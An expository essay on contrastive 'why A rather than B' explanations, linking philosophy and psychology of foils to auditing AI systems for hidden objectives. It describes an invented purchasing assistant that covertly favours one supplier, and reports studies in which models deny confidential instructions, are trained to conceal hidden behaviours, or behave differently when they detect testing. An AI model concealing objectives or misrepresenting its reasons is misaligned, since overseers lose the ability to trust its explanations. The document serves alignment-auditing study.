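# Choosing the foil in contrastive explanations of AI decisions: can asking "why A rather than B" reveal hidden objectives?

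## Contrastive questions and audits for hidden objectives

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why A rather than B?". In work on artificial intelligence, the question is usually why a model chose one option over another that was available. Philosophers and psychologists have studied such questions for decades, and a central finding is that the alternative a questioner has in mind largely determines which causes count as an answer. More recently, researchers have begun to use contrasts to identify an AI system's objectives. A model may systematically promote something that its developers or users did not intend and that it does not disclose. Comparing the option it chose with a suitable alternative might reveal this.

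### Facts, foils and the parties to an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. One of its examples is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?". The questioner may have expected Elizabeth to leave the door closed or to open the window, or may have expected Michael to open the door. What actually happened is called the fact, the alternative is the foil, and all the alternatives under consideration make up the question's contrast class. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. The terms fact and foil come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that an answer must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of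 the foil.

The party that gives an explanation (the explainer) and the party that asked for it (the explainee) can have different aims. Miller notes that if an AI system explains itself to win trust, a persuasive account may work better than giving the true cause. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision. Faithfulness matters most to an overseer, the person or institution that examines a model and must decide whether to trust it, because the explainer may be the system under suspicion.

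For example, a company might use an AI assistant to help it buy supplies. The assistant is supposed to compare suppliers' offers on price, delivery time and quality, then recommend one. It also favours one supplier, A, and never mentions this. The bias is mild enough that the assistant doesn't recommend A when A's offer is plainly worse, so each recommendation looks sensible on its own. A buyer who expected supplier B asks, "Why A rather than B?" The recommendation of A is the fact, B is the foil, the assistant is the explainer and the buyer is the explainee. If the company's auditor asks the same question to decide whether to keep the assistant, the auditor is the overseer.

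The example is invented, but its parts are plausible. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 readers choose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one. When they talked to a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four of them reported any steering. The experimenters wrote the instructions themselves, so the result is evidence about how well buyers notice such steering, not how common it is in commercial products. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 book flights for conference visitors, with a confidential instruction to book only American Airlines even though its flights cost far more. When asked afterwards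 whether it had a hidden objective, the model denied it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as the investigation of AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. The researchers trained 56 models for auditors to practise on, each with one of 14 such behaviours. Many of the models at first readily disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to, reasoning that a more capable model might conceal its behaviour without this training.

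### Decision boundaries and objectives

Suppose the price in supplier A's offer rises step by step while everything else in the file stays the same. At some price, the assistant switches from recommending A to recommending B. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs at which a model's choice switches from one option to another. When there are few possible inputs, a researcher can map it completely. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether a person of a given age and level of education earned more than $50,000 a year, for all 1,920 combinations in their dataset. Laying out the answers on a grid shows where "no" turns into "yes". An assistant that reads offers in free text has far too many possible inputs to map this way, so an overseer knows its boundary only at the points that someone has tested.

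The position of the boundary between choosing A and choosing B is some evidence of the assistant's objective. An assistant that chooses only on value for money switches to B as soon as B's offer is better on balance, while one that favours A switches only when B's offer is better by a larger margin.

An objective here means something that a model's choices systematically promote. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls a model's behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if the behaviour can be viewed as performing that task well there. This definition does not require the model to represent the goal internally or desire it. An objective is hidden if the developers or users did not intend it and the model does not disclose it. The assistant's hidden objective is more business for A, whether it comes from an instruction that a vendor slipped in or from training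 on old purchase records in which A usually won.

Under this definition, several goals can fit the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a simple grid world to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, which destroyed a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. An agent would score well whether it always preferred shields to apples or preferred them only while monsters remained. In 200-step episodes, these two goals lead to different behaviour, because a competent agent soon destroys all the monsters. The agent trained on 25-step episodes then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes avoided this mistake, having experienced a world without monsters during training.

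Current language models present the same difficulty. In training, an automated grader typically scores the model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a model that does what the grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. An observer can tell which one the model was following only when the grader's rewards and the developers' intentions diverge, or when the model believes they do.

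*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), following earlier work by Amin and Singh, distinguishes two reasons why behaviour may not reveal a system's objective. The first is harmless because the objectives differ only in ways that never affect a choice, as when every reward is doubled. The second is a problem because two objectives can produce the same behaviour so far but require different behaviour in a situation that has not yet arisen. A foil can supply that situation. If A's offers have always been either the best available or clearly inferior, then "pick the best value" and "pick A unless it is clearly worse" have always produced the same recommendations. An offer slightly better than A's would lead them to different recommendations.

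Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts the general point formally. Let θ be a hypothesis about what the model is after and E a finite set of tests. Each hypothesis implies a probability distribution P<sub>θ</sub> over the data that the tests could yield. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are equivalent under E if

P<sub>θ</sub>(D) = P<sub>θ′</sub>(D) for every possible dataset D,

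and the tests can verify θ only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. Santos-Grueiro proves that if the model can also pick up signs that it is under test and behave accordingly, good behaviour in the tests does not single out one hypothesis. It narrows the field to a class of them. The theorem rests on assumptions about how flexible the model is and how little the tester can see, and it leaves tests with real work to do, since any hypothesis that predicts different data can still be ruled out.

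### Three ways to ask why a model chose A rather than B

The question "why A rather than B?" can refer to three quite different procedures, and evidence that one works is not evidence that the others do.

An overseer can ask the model in words, but the answer may not be faithful. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave a small Llama model short profiles of six films and asked which of two films had the director who died later. The model chose one film. When asked what it had ruled out, it named another, *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that its profile did not mention the director's death.

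An overseer with access to the model's scores or internal workings can instead compute the contrast. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. The difference

Δℓ = ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)

measures how strongly the model prefers token A to token B. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, divide this difference among the words of the input and the model's internal states, so that each receives a share of the credit. The subtraction removes whatever favoured both tokens alike. An earlier paper, *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), illustrates the gain with the language model GPT-2, which completed "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Methods without a foil tend to credit the word just before the gap. When the question is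 why "barking" instead of "crying", or instead of "walking", the credit spreads in a more informative way. In the purchasing case, an overseer would want to know how large a share went to the supplier's name.

Finally, an overseer can rerun the model on altered options and see whether the choice changes. Rastogi did this with the rejected film, *The Hole in the Wall*. Adding a sentence to its profile stating that the director had died in 2010 made the model switch to that film, while adding an unrelated sentence of about the same length in the same place did not. The statement about the director was false, but the test required only that it fill the gap identified in the model's explanation. To test the purchasing assistant this way, an auditor could swap the names on two offers and ask for a new recommendation.

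The film example also shows that the procedures can disagree. What the model said and the rerun both indicated that the missing date mattered. Rastogi also recorded the probability that the model gave to the rejected film when forced to answer with a single letter. It was 0.055 at the start, 0.079 with the relevant sentence and 0.089 with the irrelevant one. Someone looking only at those scores would have concluded that the date made no particular difference.

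The procedures also require different kinds of access. Anyone who can use a model can question it or rerun it, so auditors call these black-box methods. Attribution to internal states is a white-box method, which for a commercial model usually requires the developer's cooperation.

### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Writers on AI often treat contrastive and counterfactual explanations as the same thing. A contrastive explanation gives the difference between two outputs, namely what counted for A but not for B. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have led the model to a different output, and *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, adds that the change should be minimal. Suppose the assistant has offers from A, B and C. "A quoted a lower price than B" is a contrastive explanation. "If A had needed another week to deliver, the recommendation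 would have gone to C" is a counterfactual one. A buyer who expected B would learn nothing about B from the counterfactual explanation, though it may be true.

Miller also warns against confusing foils with the counterfactuals in theories of causation. A counterfactual in that sense is the imagined case in which the cause is absent, while a foil is the imagined outcome that someone expected in place of the fact.

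Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) observe in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that the distinction between counterfactual and contrastive explanations is less clear when a model has only two possible outputs. Mayne and colleagues describe a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease, then states that it would have said low risk at 110. Because "low" is the only alternative to "high", any input change that stops the model from answering "high" makes it answer "low", so the changed input also answers the question "why high rather than low?". With three or more possible outputs, a change can move the model away from its original output without producing the foil the questioner had in mind.

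### From a contrast to an objective

An audit that asks "why A rather than B?" to expose a hidden objective needs a well-chosen foil, then a true answer about where the decision boundary lies, and then a sound inference from that boundary to the objective. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

A badly chosen foil yields a true but useless answer. If B is slower and more expensive than A, an assistant that favours A can truthfully give those reasons for choosing it, and an assistant with no favourites would give the same ones.

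Even with a better foil, the model's answer may be false. The booking agent that Li and colleagues questioned denied having received an instruction that it had been given. A false answer is not always concealment, though. Mayne and colleagues found that language models often misplace their own decision boundaries on tasks where they have nothing to hide. Computed contrasts do not rely on the model's own account, but Tan and colleagues report that theirs were informative for only some errors. Reruns come closest to measuring the boundary directly, but they cover only the points tested, and an altered offer may differ from the original in ways the auditor did not intend.

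Even when every earlier step is right, the auditor can still infer the wrong objective. Suppose the auditor presents two offers that differ only in the supplier's name, and the assistant picks A every time, whichever order the offers come in. The name evidently shifts the boundary. We would expect this of an assistant that promotes A's business, but also of one that pursues exactly what the company wants and has learned from old order records, rightly or wrongly, that A delivers on time. To tell these apart, the auditor needs another comparison, such as two offers that both include a full delivery record, with A's record being the worse one.

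## Philosophical accounts of what a foil does to an explanation

In a well-known story, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used the story in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) to show that a why-question can be ambiguous. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2017) recounts that the priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leading a morally good life. Sutton's reply was a good explanation of why he robbed banks rather than other establishments, which was not the contrast the priest had in mind. The anecdote is apocryphal, according to *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, and in other versions reporters or gaolers ask the question.

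### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Sylvain Bromberger, an early theorist of why-questions, gave them all the form "Why is it the case that P?", where P is a statement. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, objects that this form doesn't distinguish between questions that need different answers. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why it was Adam who ate it, why he chose the apple over the other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the foil is handing it back, but not if the foil is another fruit. Van Fraassen credits the point to Garfinkel and Jon Dorling, and before them to Bengt Hansson, who had discussed it in an unpublished manuscript circulated in 1974.

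Van Fraassen identifies a why-question Q with three components:

Q = ⟨P<sub>k</sub>, X, R⟩

The topic P<sub>k</sub> is the proposition to be explained. The contrast class X is a set of propositions containing the topic and its alternatives. The relevance relation R determines what kind of thing counts as a reason. For example, "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" could both answer "Why does the blood circulate?" The first suits someone who wants to know the mechanism, and the second someone who wants to know the function, even if both people have the same alternatives in mind.

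A direct answer has the form "P<sub>k</sub>, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Whoever gives it asserts that the topic is true, that the other members of the contrast class are false, and that A is true. The word "because" signals that A is relevant in the sense that R lays down. A why-question therefore presupposes that:

- its topic is true;
- nothing else in its contrast class is true;
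- at least one proposition that bears the relation R to the topic and contrast class is true.

Whether a question arises also depends on the body of theory and fact that the questioner and audience already accept, which van Fraassen calls K. The question arises if K implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and does not imply that every relevant answer is false. K need not contain the answer.

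His main example is paresis, a disease that only a small proportion of people with untreated syphilis develop. A mother asks why her eldest son has it. If she is comparing him with her other sons, "because he had latent untreated syphilis" is a good answer. But if someone asks why he has it just after hearing that everyone in his country club has a history of untreated syphilis, the question has no answer, although his medical history is the same in both cases.

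Van Fraassen found it harder to say how much an answer favours the topic over its alternatives. Hansson had proposed that A is a good answer if the topic's probability given A is above the average for the n members of the contrast class:

Pr(P<sub>k</sub> | A) > (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> Pr(P<sub>i</sub> | A)

This test is too easy to pass. Nearly everyone with a cold who takes vitamin C recovers. If the contrast class contains only recovering and not recovering, the two probabilities add up to one, so their average is one half. Taking vitamin C would then count as explaining the recovery even if it has no effect on colds.

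Van Fraassen instead judges an answer by how it changes the probabilities. He starts from background knowledge that excludes the topic, the fact to be explained, since otherwise it would already be certain. An answer does well if adding it makes the topic more probable and the alternatives less so, and best if it makes the topic certain and rules the alternatives out. By this test, citing an ineffective vitamin explains nothing. But van Fraassen offers no exact measure, and he says that which part of the background knowledge to use depends on context.

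### Which causes a foil selects

Other philosophers begin with causes and ask which of them a foil makes explanatory. Suppose a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen and hay, but most people would mention only the cigarette. In the 1980s, Germund Hesslow attributed such preferences to an implicit comparison, for instance with the same barn on other days. On his account, a cause explains the fire only if the barn would not have burned without it and it accounts for the difference between this barn and the cases used for comparison. Oxygen doesn't explain the fire because it was there on the other days too. If the comparison is with a barn where someone dropped a cigarette on bare concrete, the hay becomes the explanation.

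In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives an example in which people with different interests choose different causes. A peasant in India may blame a famine on drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to store enough food. The drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of reserves may explain why the famine occurred in India rather than in other countries.

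David Lewis proposed a test for whether a cause of E explains why E happened rather than F. It does if it would not have been a cause of F, had F happened instead. His example was his own visit to Monash University in 1979. Monash's invitation explains why he went there rather than to Oxford, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. He also went to Monash because he wanted to be somewhere he had good friends. But he had good friends in Oxford as well, so the same desire would have been a cause of his going there, and it does not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

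Lipton then supposes that Oxford had invited Lewis too. The invitation from Monash would no longer explain why he went there rather than to Oxford. Yet it still passes Lewis's test, because it was a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Lewis might reply that the test applies to types of cause, so that no invitation from anyone may be among the causes of a trip to Oxford. Lipton shows that this excludes too much. If only Monash invited Lewis and he never travels without an invitation, the Monash invitation does explain his choice. But a trip to Oxford would also have had an invitation among its causes, so the revised test would reject that explanation.

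Under Lipton's own rule, the difference condition, a cause explains why the fact occurred rather than the foil only if it has no counterpart in the actual history of the foil's not happening. The invitation from Monash therefore explains the choice if Oxford sent no invitation, but not if it did. Lewis's test instead uses a hypothetical history in which he went to Oxford and something caused him to go.

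Lipton modelled his account on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the reasoning behind controlled experiments. If an effect occurs in one case but not in another, and the only relevant difference is a factor present in the first, Mill would infer that this factor is a cause. Lipton instead starts with known causes and uses them to explain the difference in outcome.

He also lists problems he had not solved. One is what counts as a counterpart. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that has nothing to do with why he did not go to Oxford. Another is that some contrasts involve only one case. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, and there was no second thermometer to compare it with. A third is that fact and foil usually differ in several ways, which may work against each other. The purchasing assistant would normally face this problem,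 since A may be cheaper while B delivers sooner. Miller later restated the difference condition using formal causal models.

### Whether "rather than" means "and not"

In 1988, Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" means only "why P and not Q?". If so, answering it requires ordinary explanations of why P happened and why Q did not, and the contrast adds nothing.

Lipton replies that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) examines this reply at length. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* one evening when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he went to *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out at all. If an answer can explain "P rather than Q" without explaining P, then "why P rather than Q?"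 and "why P?" are different questions.

John Carroll, who defended a view like Temple's, responded that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this implausible because preferences only rank options. Someone who prefers contemporary plays could still hate them, but hate older ones more. Gijsbers also imagines a man who keeps stabbing his own hand and says that putting it in a fire would hurt more. This might explain why he chose the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself.

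Lipton also argued that a contrast can be harder to explain than the fact alone. Kate's writing a good essay might explain why she won an essay prize, but to explain why she won rather than Frank, her essay must have been better than his. Gijsbers accepts this requirement but denies that it distinguishes the contrastive question from the question of why Kate won. If Frank may have written a good essay too, the quality of Kate's does not explain her win, even without the contrast.

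Christopher Hitchcock found a way to keep ordinary explanation fundamental without denying that contrasts can be easier to explain. He analyses "why P rather than Q?" as "why P, given that either P or Q happened?". On his probabilistic theory, a factor A is relevant to the contrast if

Pr(P | A, B, P or Q) ≠ Pr(P | B, P or Q),

where B is the background knowledge. Once we take it as given that Lipton went to one of the two plays, his taste for contemporary drama may be enough to explain which one. Gijsbers objected in 2011 that this concedes the main point, since the contrastive question then allows the explainer to take something for granted that the plain question does not.

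By 2017, Gijsbers considered the remaining dispute merely verbal. A full explanation of P, which nobody ever gives, would include everything that made a difference to P, and an explanation of P rather than Q is a fragment of it. Gijsbers imagines seeing a colleague, Peter, fall past a third-floor office window. Peter was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier, and nothing was there to stop him. With the laws of motion, these facts are sufficient for the event, but they do not explain why Peter is outside the window rather than safely inside. An overseer who receives a true answer to "why A rather than B?" likewise has only a fragment of the explanation, and the choice of B determines which fragment.

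### Comparisons with a second case

Some foils could have happened along with the fact, although the phrase "rather than" suggests otherwise. Lewis could not be in Melbourne and Oxford at once, but philosophers also ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, when both men could have had it. Lipton calls such foils compatible. Under his condition, Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if only Smith had syphilis, but not if Jones had it too. Lewis's test wrongly accepts Smith's syphilis as an explanation even when both men had syphilis, because Smith's syphilis would not have been a cause of Jones's paresis.

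Lipton suggests that a compatible foil is usually a surrogate. The questioner wants to know what would have been different about Smith if he had not become ill, but nobody can observe that, so Jones takes the place of a healthy Smith. Using a surrogate also makes the question more precise. If Smith had been healthy, his past could have differed in many ways. Comparing Smith with Jones holds fixed everything their histories share, including similarities the questioner does not know about. Petri Ylikoski takes a stricter view. He holds that fact and foil must exclude each other, and that a second case only stands in for an alternative that excludes the fact.

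Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber sort contrasts into three types, which Miller's survey also uses. A questioner may ask why an object has one property rather than another, why two objects have different properties, or why one object has different properties at different times. Sutton and the priest had different contrasts in mind, both of the first type. Comparing India with other countries is a contrast between objects, and comparing this year's famine with earlier harvests is a contrast between times.

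In the 2011 work, Gijsbers argues that Lipton, Carroll and many others have failed to distinguish contrast classes from contrasts of parallels. In a contrast class, the alternatives exclude each other, and one explanation covers them all. To explain why Adam ate the apple is to explain why he did not throw it away. The question about Smith and Jones is a contrast of parallels, which combines two questions: why Smith got paresis rather than staying healthy, and why Jones stayed healthy rather than getting it. Both questions have the same alternatives but different outcomes, and answering them means applying the same generalisation to each man. Gijsbers argues that Carroll relied on examples of this kind and so came to think that every contrastive question is two questions.

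The distinction matters when people question AI systems. "Why did the assistant recommend A rather than B?" involves a contrast class, because the assistant makes only one recommendation. If an auditor changes the name on an offer and runs the assistant again, the contrast is one of parallels, because there are two recommendations to explain. The second run can stand in for what would have happened in the first if the name had been different, but only as far as the two runs are otherwise alike.

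### Restricting what counts as relevant

Van Fraassen's theory leaves the relevance relation R to context, and in 1987 Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued that this makes the theory far too permissive. In their example, the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class is his dying on other days of that year, and R is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then counts as relevant and, combined with astrological theory, could favour the correct date. They concluded that on van Fraassen's theory "almost anything can explain almost anything". They added that if van Fraassen restricts R to prevent this, he must accept that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe, which he denies as an empiricist.

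Following Alan Richardson, Lloyd and Anderson (1993) reply in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* that van Fraassen's book already contained the restriction. Van Fraassen writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context determines only which of the scientifically relevant factors are explanatorily relevant. He would therefore reject the astrological question, just as Kitcher and Salmon do. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also concludes that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstood the role of context. They were right that the formal definition of a why-question puts no limit on R, but van Fraassen had stated the limit earlier in the same chapter.

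Lloyd and Anderson respond to the dilemma by arguing that the restriction does not require a belief in objective relevance beyond what science provides. Scientists can identify relevant factors only by consulting the theories they accept, whether or not they think those theories reveal an independent causal order. Lloyd and Anderson therefore expect realists and empiricists to accept and reject the same questions.

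A related dispute concerns a tower and its shadow. If the sun is at an angle α above the horizon, a tower of height h casts a shadow of length l = h / tan α. Anyone can calculate l from h or h from l, but normally only the height seems to explain the length. Realists attribute this asymmetry to the direction of causation in the world. Van Fraassen attributes it to context and tells a story in which the builder chose the tower's height so that its shadow would reach a particular terrace. In that setting, the shadow's length explains the tower's height. A realist can answer that the builder's intention, which came before the tower, explains the height, so the story does not settle the dispute.

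The reply to Kitcher and Salmon works well for astrology because accepted science rules astrology out. An auditor of a language model has much less theory to rely on. Nobody has a complete account of which features of a text can change a model's choice. A supplier's name may affect the choice even though it has no bearing on the quality of the offer, so an auditor cannot dismiss such a factor as irrelevant without testing it.

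### When to reject the question

Sometimes the right response to a why-question is to correct it. Van Fraassen, following the logician Nuel Belnap, calls a reply a correction if it denies one of the question's presuppositions. If someone asks whether you wore the black hat or the white hat yesterday, and you wore no hat, the right reply is "neither".

Any presupposition of a why-question can be false. A buyer might ask why the assistant recommended A when it recommended C. Or the assistant might have recommended splitting the order between A and B, so that the foil happened too. Gijsbers gives a similar example. Someone who asks why Adam chose the apple over the pear seems to assume he would eat only one. If he was planning to eat both and started with the apple because it was nearer, a correct answer begins by saying so.

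In other cases, the fact is true and the foil false, but no relevant reason exists. The country club question is one example, and Cani discusses another from physics. A theory may give the probability that a uranium atom will decay without giving a reason why a particular atom decayed now and not later.

A foil that the assistant never had as an option needs more care. Suppose supplier B's offer was lost and never reached the assistant. If the buyer wants to know what led the assistant to recommend A and not B, the lost offer is a good explanation. But if the buyer wants to know why the assistant judged A better than B, there is no answer, because it never compared them. It should reject the question and say that it had no offer from B. If it replied that A was cheaper, this might be true, but the buyer would wrongly conclude that the assistant had chosen A over B on price.

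Rejecting a question is different from not knowing the answer. Lloyd and Anderson imagine a group in which only one person developed lung cancer, and someone who asks whether smoking history explains why. One respondent, Dick, thinks smoking is irrelevant because his tarot reader told him so. He has no scientific grounds for rejecting the question, so the most he can say is that he doesn't know. If he held a justified scientific theory on which smoking made no difference, he could reject the question. By the same standard, an assistant that cannot tell why it chose A should not claim that the question has no answer.

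### Causes shared by fact and foil

Suppose the assistant considers only suppliers that can deliver within a week, and both A and B can. This requirement helped cause the assistant to recommend A, but it does not explain why the assistant recommended A rather than B. On van Fraassen's account, the requirement does not favour A over B. On Lewis's, it would equally have been a cause of recommending B. On Lipton's, it has a counterpart in the history of B's not being chosen, and on Hesslow's, it does not distinguish the two suppliers. On Hitchcock's, once we assume that the assistant recommended A or B, we cannot use the requirement to infer which. The requirement would remain part of the answer only on Temple's view, because Temple requires a full explanation of why the assistant recommended A.

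A shared factor can still explain the choice if it was present to different degrees. If A delivers in three days and B in six, and the assistant gives weight to speed, speed may explain the choice, just as Kate won because her essay was better than Frank's. When the factor is the same for both, a correct answer omits it, however important it was to the outcome. Suppose a vendor had secretly instructed the assistant to prefer A and B to all other suppliers. That instruction might be the main reason A got the order, but a correct answer to "why A rather than B?" would not mention it. The buyer could learn of it from such an answer only by asking about a supplier that the instruction did not favour.

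## How people and AI systems infer an unstated foil

Most why-questions leave out the foil. A buyer who types "Why A?" may have expected supplier B, an order split between two suppliers, or no order until next month. Whoever answers has to work out which one the buyer had in mind, because each foil needs a different answer.

### Surprise and expectation

Miller cites research showing that people tend to ask why about events they find abnormal or unexpected. When someone expects one event and observes another, the observed event is the fact and the expected event is the foil, so an explainer who identifies the foil also learns what the asker believed.

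The psychologist Denis Hilton argues in *A conversational model of causal explanation* (1991) that every why-question has an implicit "rather than". One of his examples is why the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Japan. If the foil is defeating Japan by conventional means, people usually answer by citing the lives that an island-by-island campaign would have taken. If the foil is dropping a bomb on North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945. The war with Japan doesn't explain the first contrast, because it was common to both the bombing and a conventional campaign.

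Hilton calls his model conversational because explainers also follow the ordinary rules of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out, which are to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. An answer that cites something the asker already takes for granted is true but uninformative.

In *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, Hilton and Slugoski (1986) had earlier proposed a model in which people pick the abnormal condition as the cause. In an example from Cheng and Novick (1992), investigators of a plane crash would blame a faulty component, pilot error or wind shear, but not gravity, which acts on every flight.

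*Attribution in conversational context* describes experiments on whether people fit their explanations to what the enquirer already knows. The results favour the abnormal-condition account over one based on constant conjunction. High self-monitors, who pay close attention to how they come across, were no more likely than others to adapt their explanations, and if anything less likely.

Norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller (not the Miller of the survey) published in 1986, adds that people can find an event abnormal without having expected anything beforehand. An event can bring alternatives to mind after it happens, and it seems abnormal if those alternatives seem more normal than it does. A driver who has an accident on an unfamiliar route may think at once of the usual route, without having thought about it that morning. On this view, an explainer looking for the foil should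 consider the alternatives the outcome brings to mind, as well as what the asker predicted.

Some why-questions do not come from surprise. Miller mentions that teachers ask students for explanations to test them. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose three types of contrast Miller adopts, hold that questions asked out of curiosity about how something came about have no implicit foil. Much like a teacher, an auditor may ask "Why A rather than B?" without having expected B, so a system that treated B as her expectation would misread her.

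Relying on surprise also leaves a gap in oversight. The purchasing assistant's bias is mild, so few buyers will be surprised enough to ask about any of its recommendations.

### The cost of committing to one contrast

A single event can be unexpected in several ways. To illustrate the psychologist Harold Kelley's theory of how people identify causes, Hilton uses the example of John laughing at a comedian. We can explain this by comparing John with other people, the comedian with other comedians, or this occasion with earlier ones. If nobody else laughed, the cause is probably something about John. If John laughs at no other comedian, it is probably something about this comedian. If he has never laughed at this comedian before, it is probably something about the occasion.

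Choosing one of these comparisons can make the others harder to notice. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020), in *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, give the example of explaining why Alex, rather than somebody else, ate the cake. This directs attention to differences between people and away from differences between foods. They gave 340 adults a task in which several noisy patterns predicted the outcome, and participants had to find patterns along more than one dimension to predict as accurately as possible. Committing to one contrast, either between those who act or between the things acted on, made the other patterns harder to discover. Their one-page report does not give the size of the effect.

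The result suggests a risk for overseers. An auditor who always asks why the assistant chose supplier A rather than another will look for differences between suppliers. But if the assistant favours A only on large orders, or only when a particular employee is buying, she may find the pattern sooner by comparing orders or buyers.

Hilton also distinguishes explaining an event from attributing a disposition. Suppose Paul helps Linda. Almost everyone who knows Linda helps her, and Paul helps almost everyone he knows, but until now he has hardly ever helped Linda. In experiments with cases like this, most people attribute the event to something about the occasion, but they would probably still call Paul helpful. Hilton argues that people explain an event by Mill's method of difference, comparing it with a case where it did not happen. To attribute a disposition, they use Mill's method of agreement,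 looking for what many cases of helping have in common.

A hidden objective is closer to a disposition than to the cause of one event. The assistant may truthfully say that it chose A this time because B's price had gone up. That would correctly explain one recommendation but leave out a preference for A that is visible only across many recommendations.

### How people infer the foil

In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested three cues that an explainer might use to infer the foil: which event seemed most likely beforehand, which is most similar to what happened, and which seems in hindsight most likely to have happened instead.

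They wrote 15 short vignettes, three variations on each of five scenarios. In one scenario, someone asks, "Why did Sally open the window?" Each vignette came with three possible foils. Depending on the vignette, these might involve a different action, person, or object, or nothing happening at all.

The researchers recruited 200 adults in the United States and divided them into four groups of about 50. Everyone read all 15 vignettes, but each group answered a different question about them:

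- what the person asking "why" meant;
- what could happen next, before learning what did happen;
- which alternative was closest to what happened;
- what could have happened instead.

Besch and Gerstenberg calculated the percentage of each group that chose each of the 45 options, then compared the first group's choices of foil with the other groups' answers. Foil choices correlated most strongly with hindsight judgments of what could have happened instead (r = 0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and prior expectation (0.58). Hindsight judgments on their own accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices, closeness for 37% and prior expectation for 33%.

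A second analysis used participants' individual choices instead of percentages. Hindsight and closeness both predicted these choices better than a baseline that treated all three options as equally likely, while prior expectation did worse than the baseline.

One version of the Sally scenario shows how an outcome can change the likely foil. Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anyone acts, a reader might expect Frank to do something. Once Sally has opened the window, the reader can infer that she was hot too or wanted to do Frank a favour, so the most natural foil is that she would turn on the air conditioning. This fits norm theory's claim that events bring their own alternatives to mind.

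The experiment separates the cues less cleanly than the three correlations suggest. Hindsight and prior expectation correlated at 0.86, so they usually favoured the same option. The wording of the hindsight question, "What could have happened instead?", may also have raised hindsight's correlation, since it is close to a request for the foil. Participants chose from three options that the researchers had written, whereas in ordinary conversation an explainer has to think of the possible foils before choosing among them.

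Participants were also told to assume that the asker knew everything they knew about the scenario. An overseer and an AI system rarely have the same information. For example, the buyer may know that B delivered well last year, while the assistant has seen only this year's offers. Stress can also help identify the foil in speech, but not in written vignettes. "Why did *Sally* open the window?" suggests that the asker expected someone else to do it.

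### How language models infer the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same vignettes, questions and options to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and two much smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered each question 50 times, with no memory of its earlier answers, and could reply only with the letter of an option.

Llama's most frequent choice of foil matched the most frequent human choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes. GPT-5.2 matched it in 10, Mistral in 6 and Qwen in 5. With three options per vignette, random guessing would produce about five matches, so Qwen did no better than chance.

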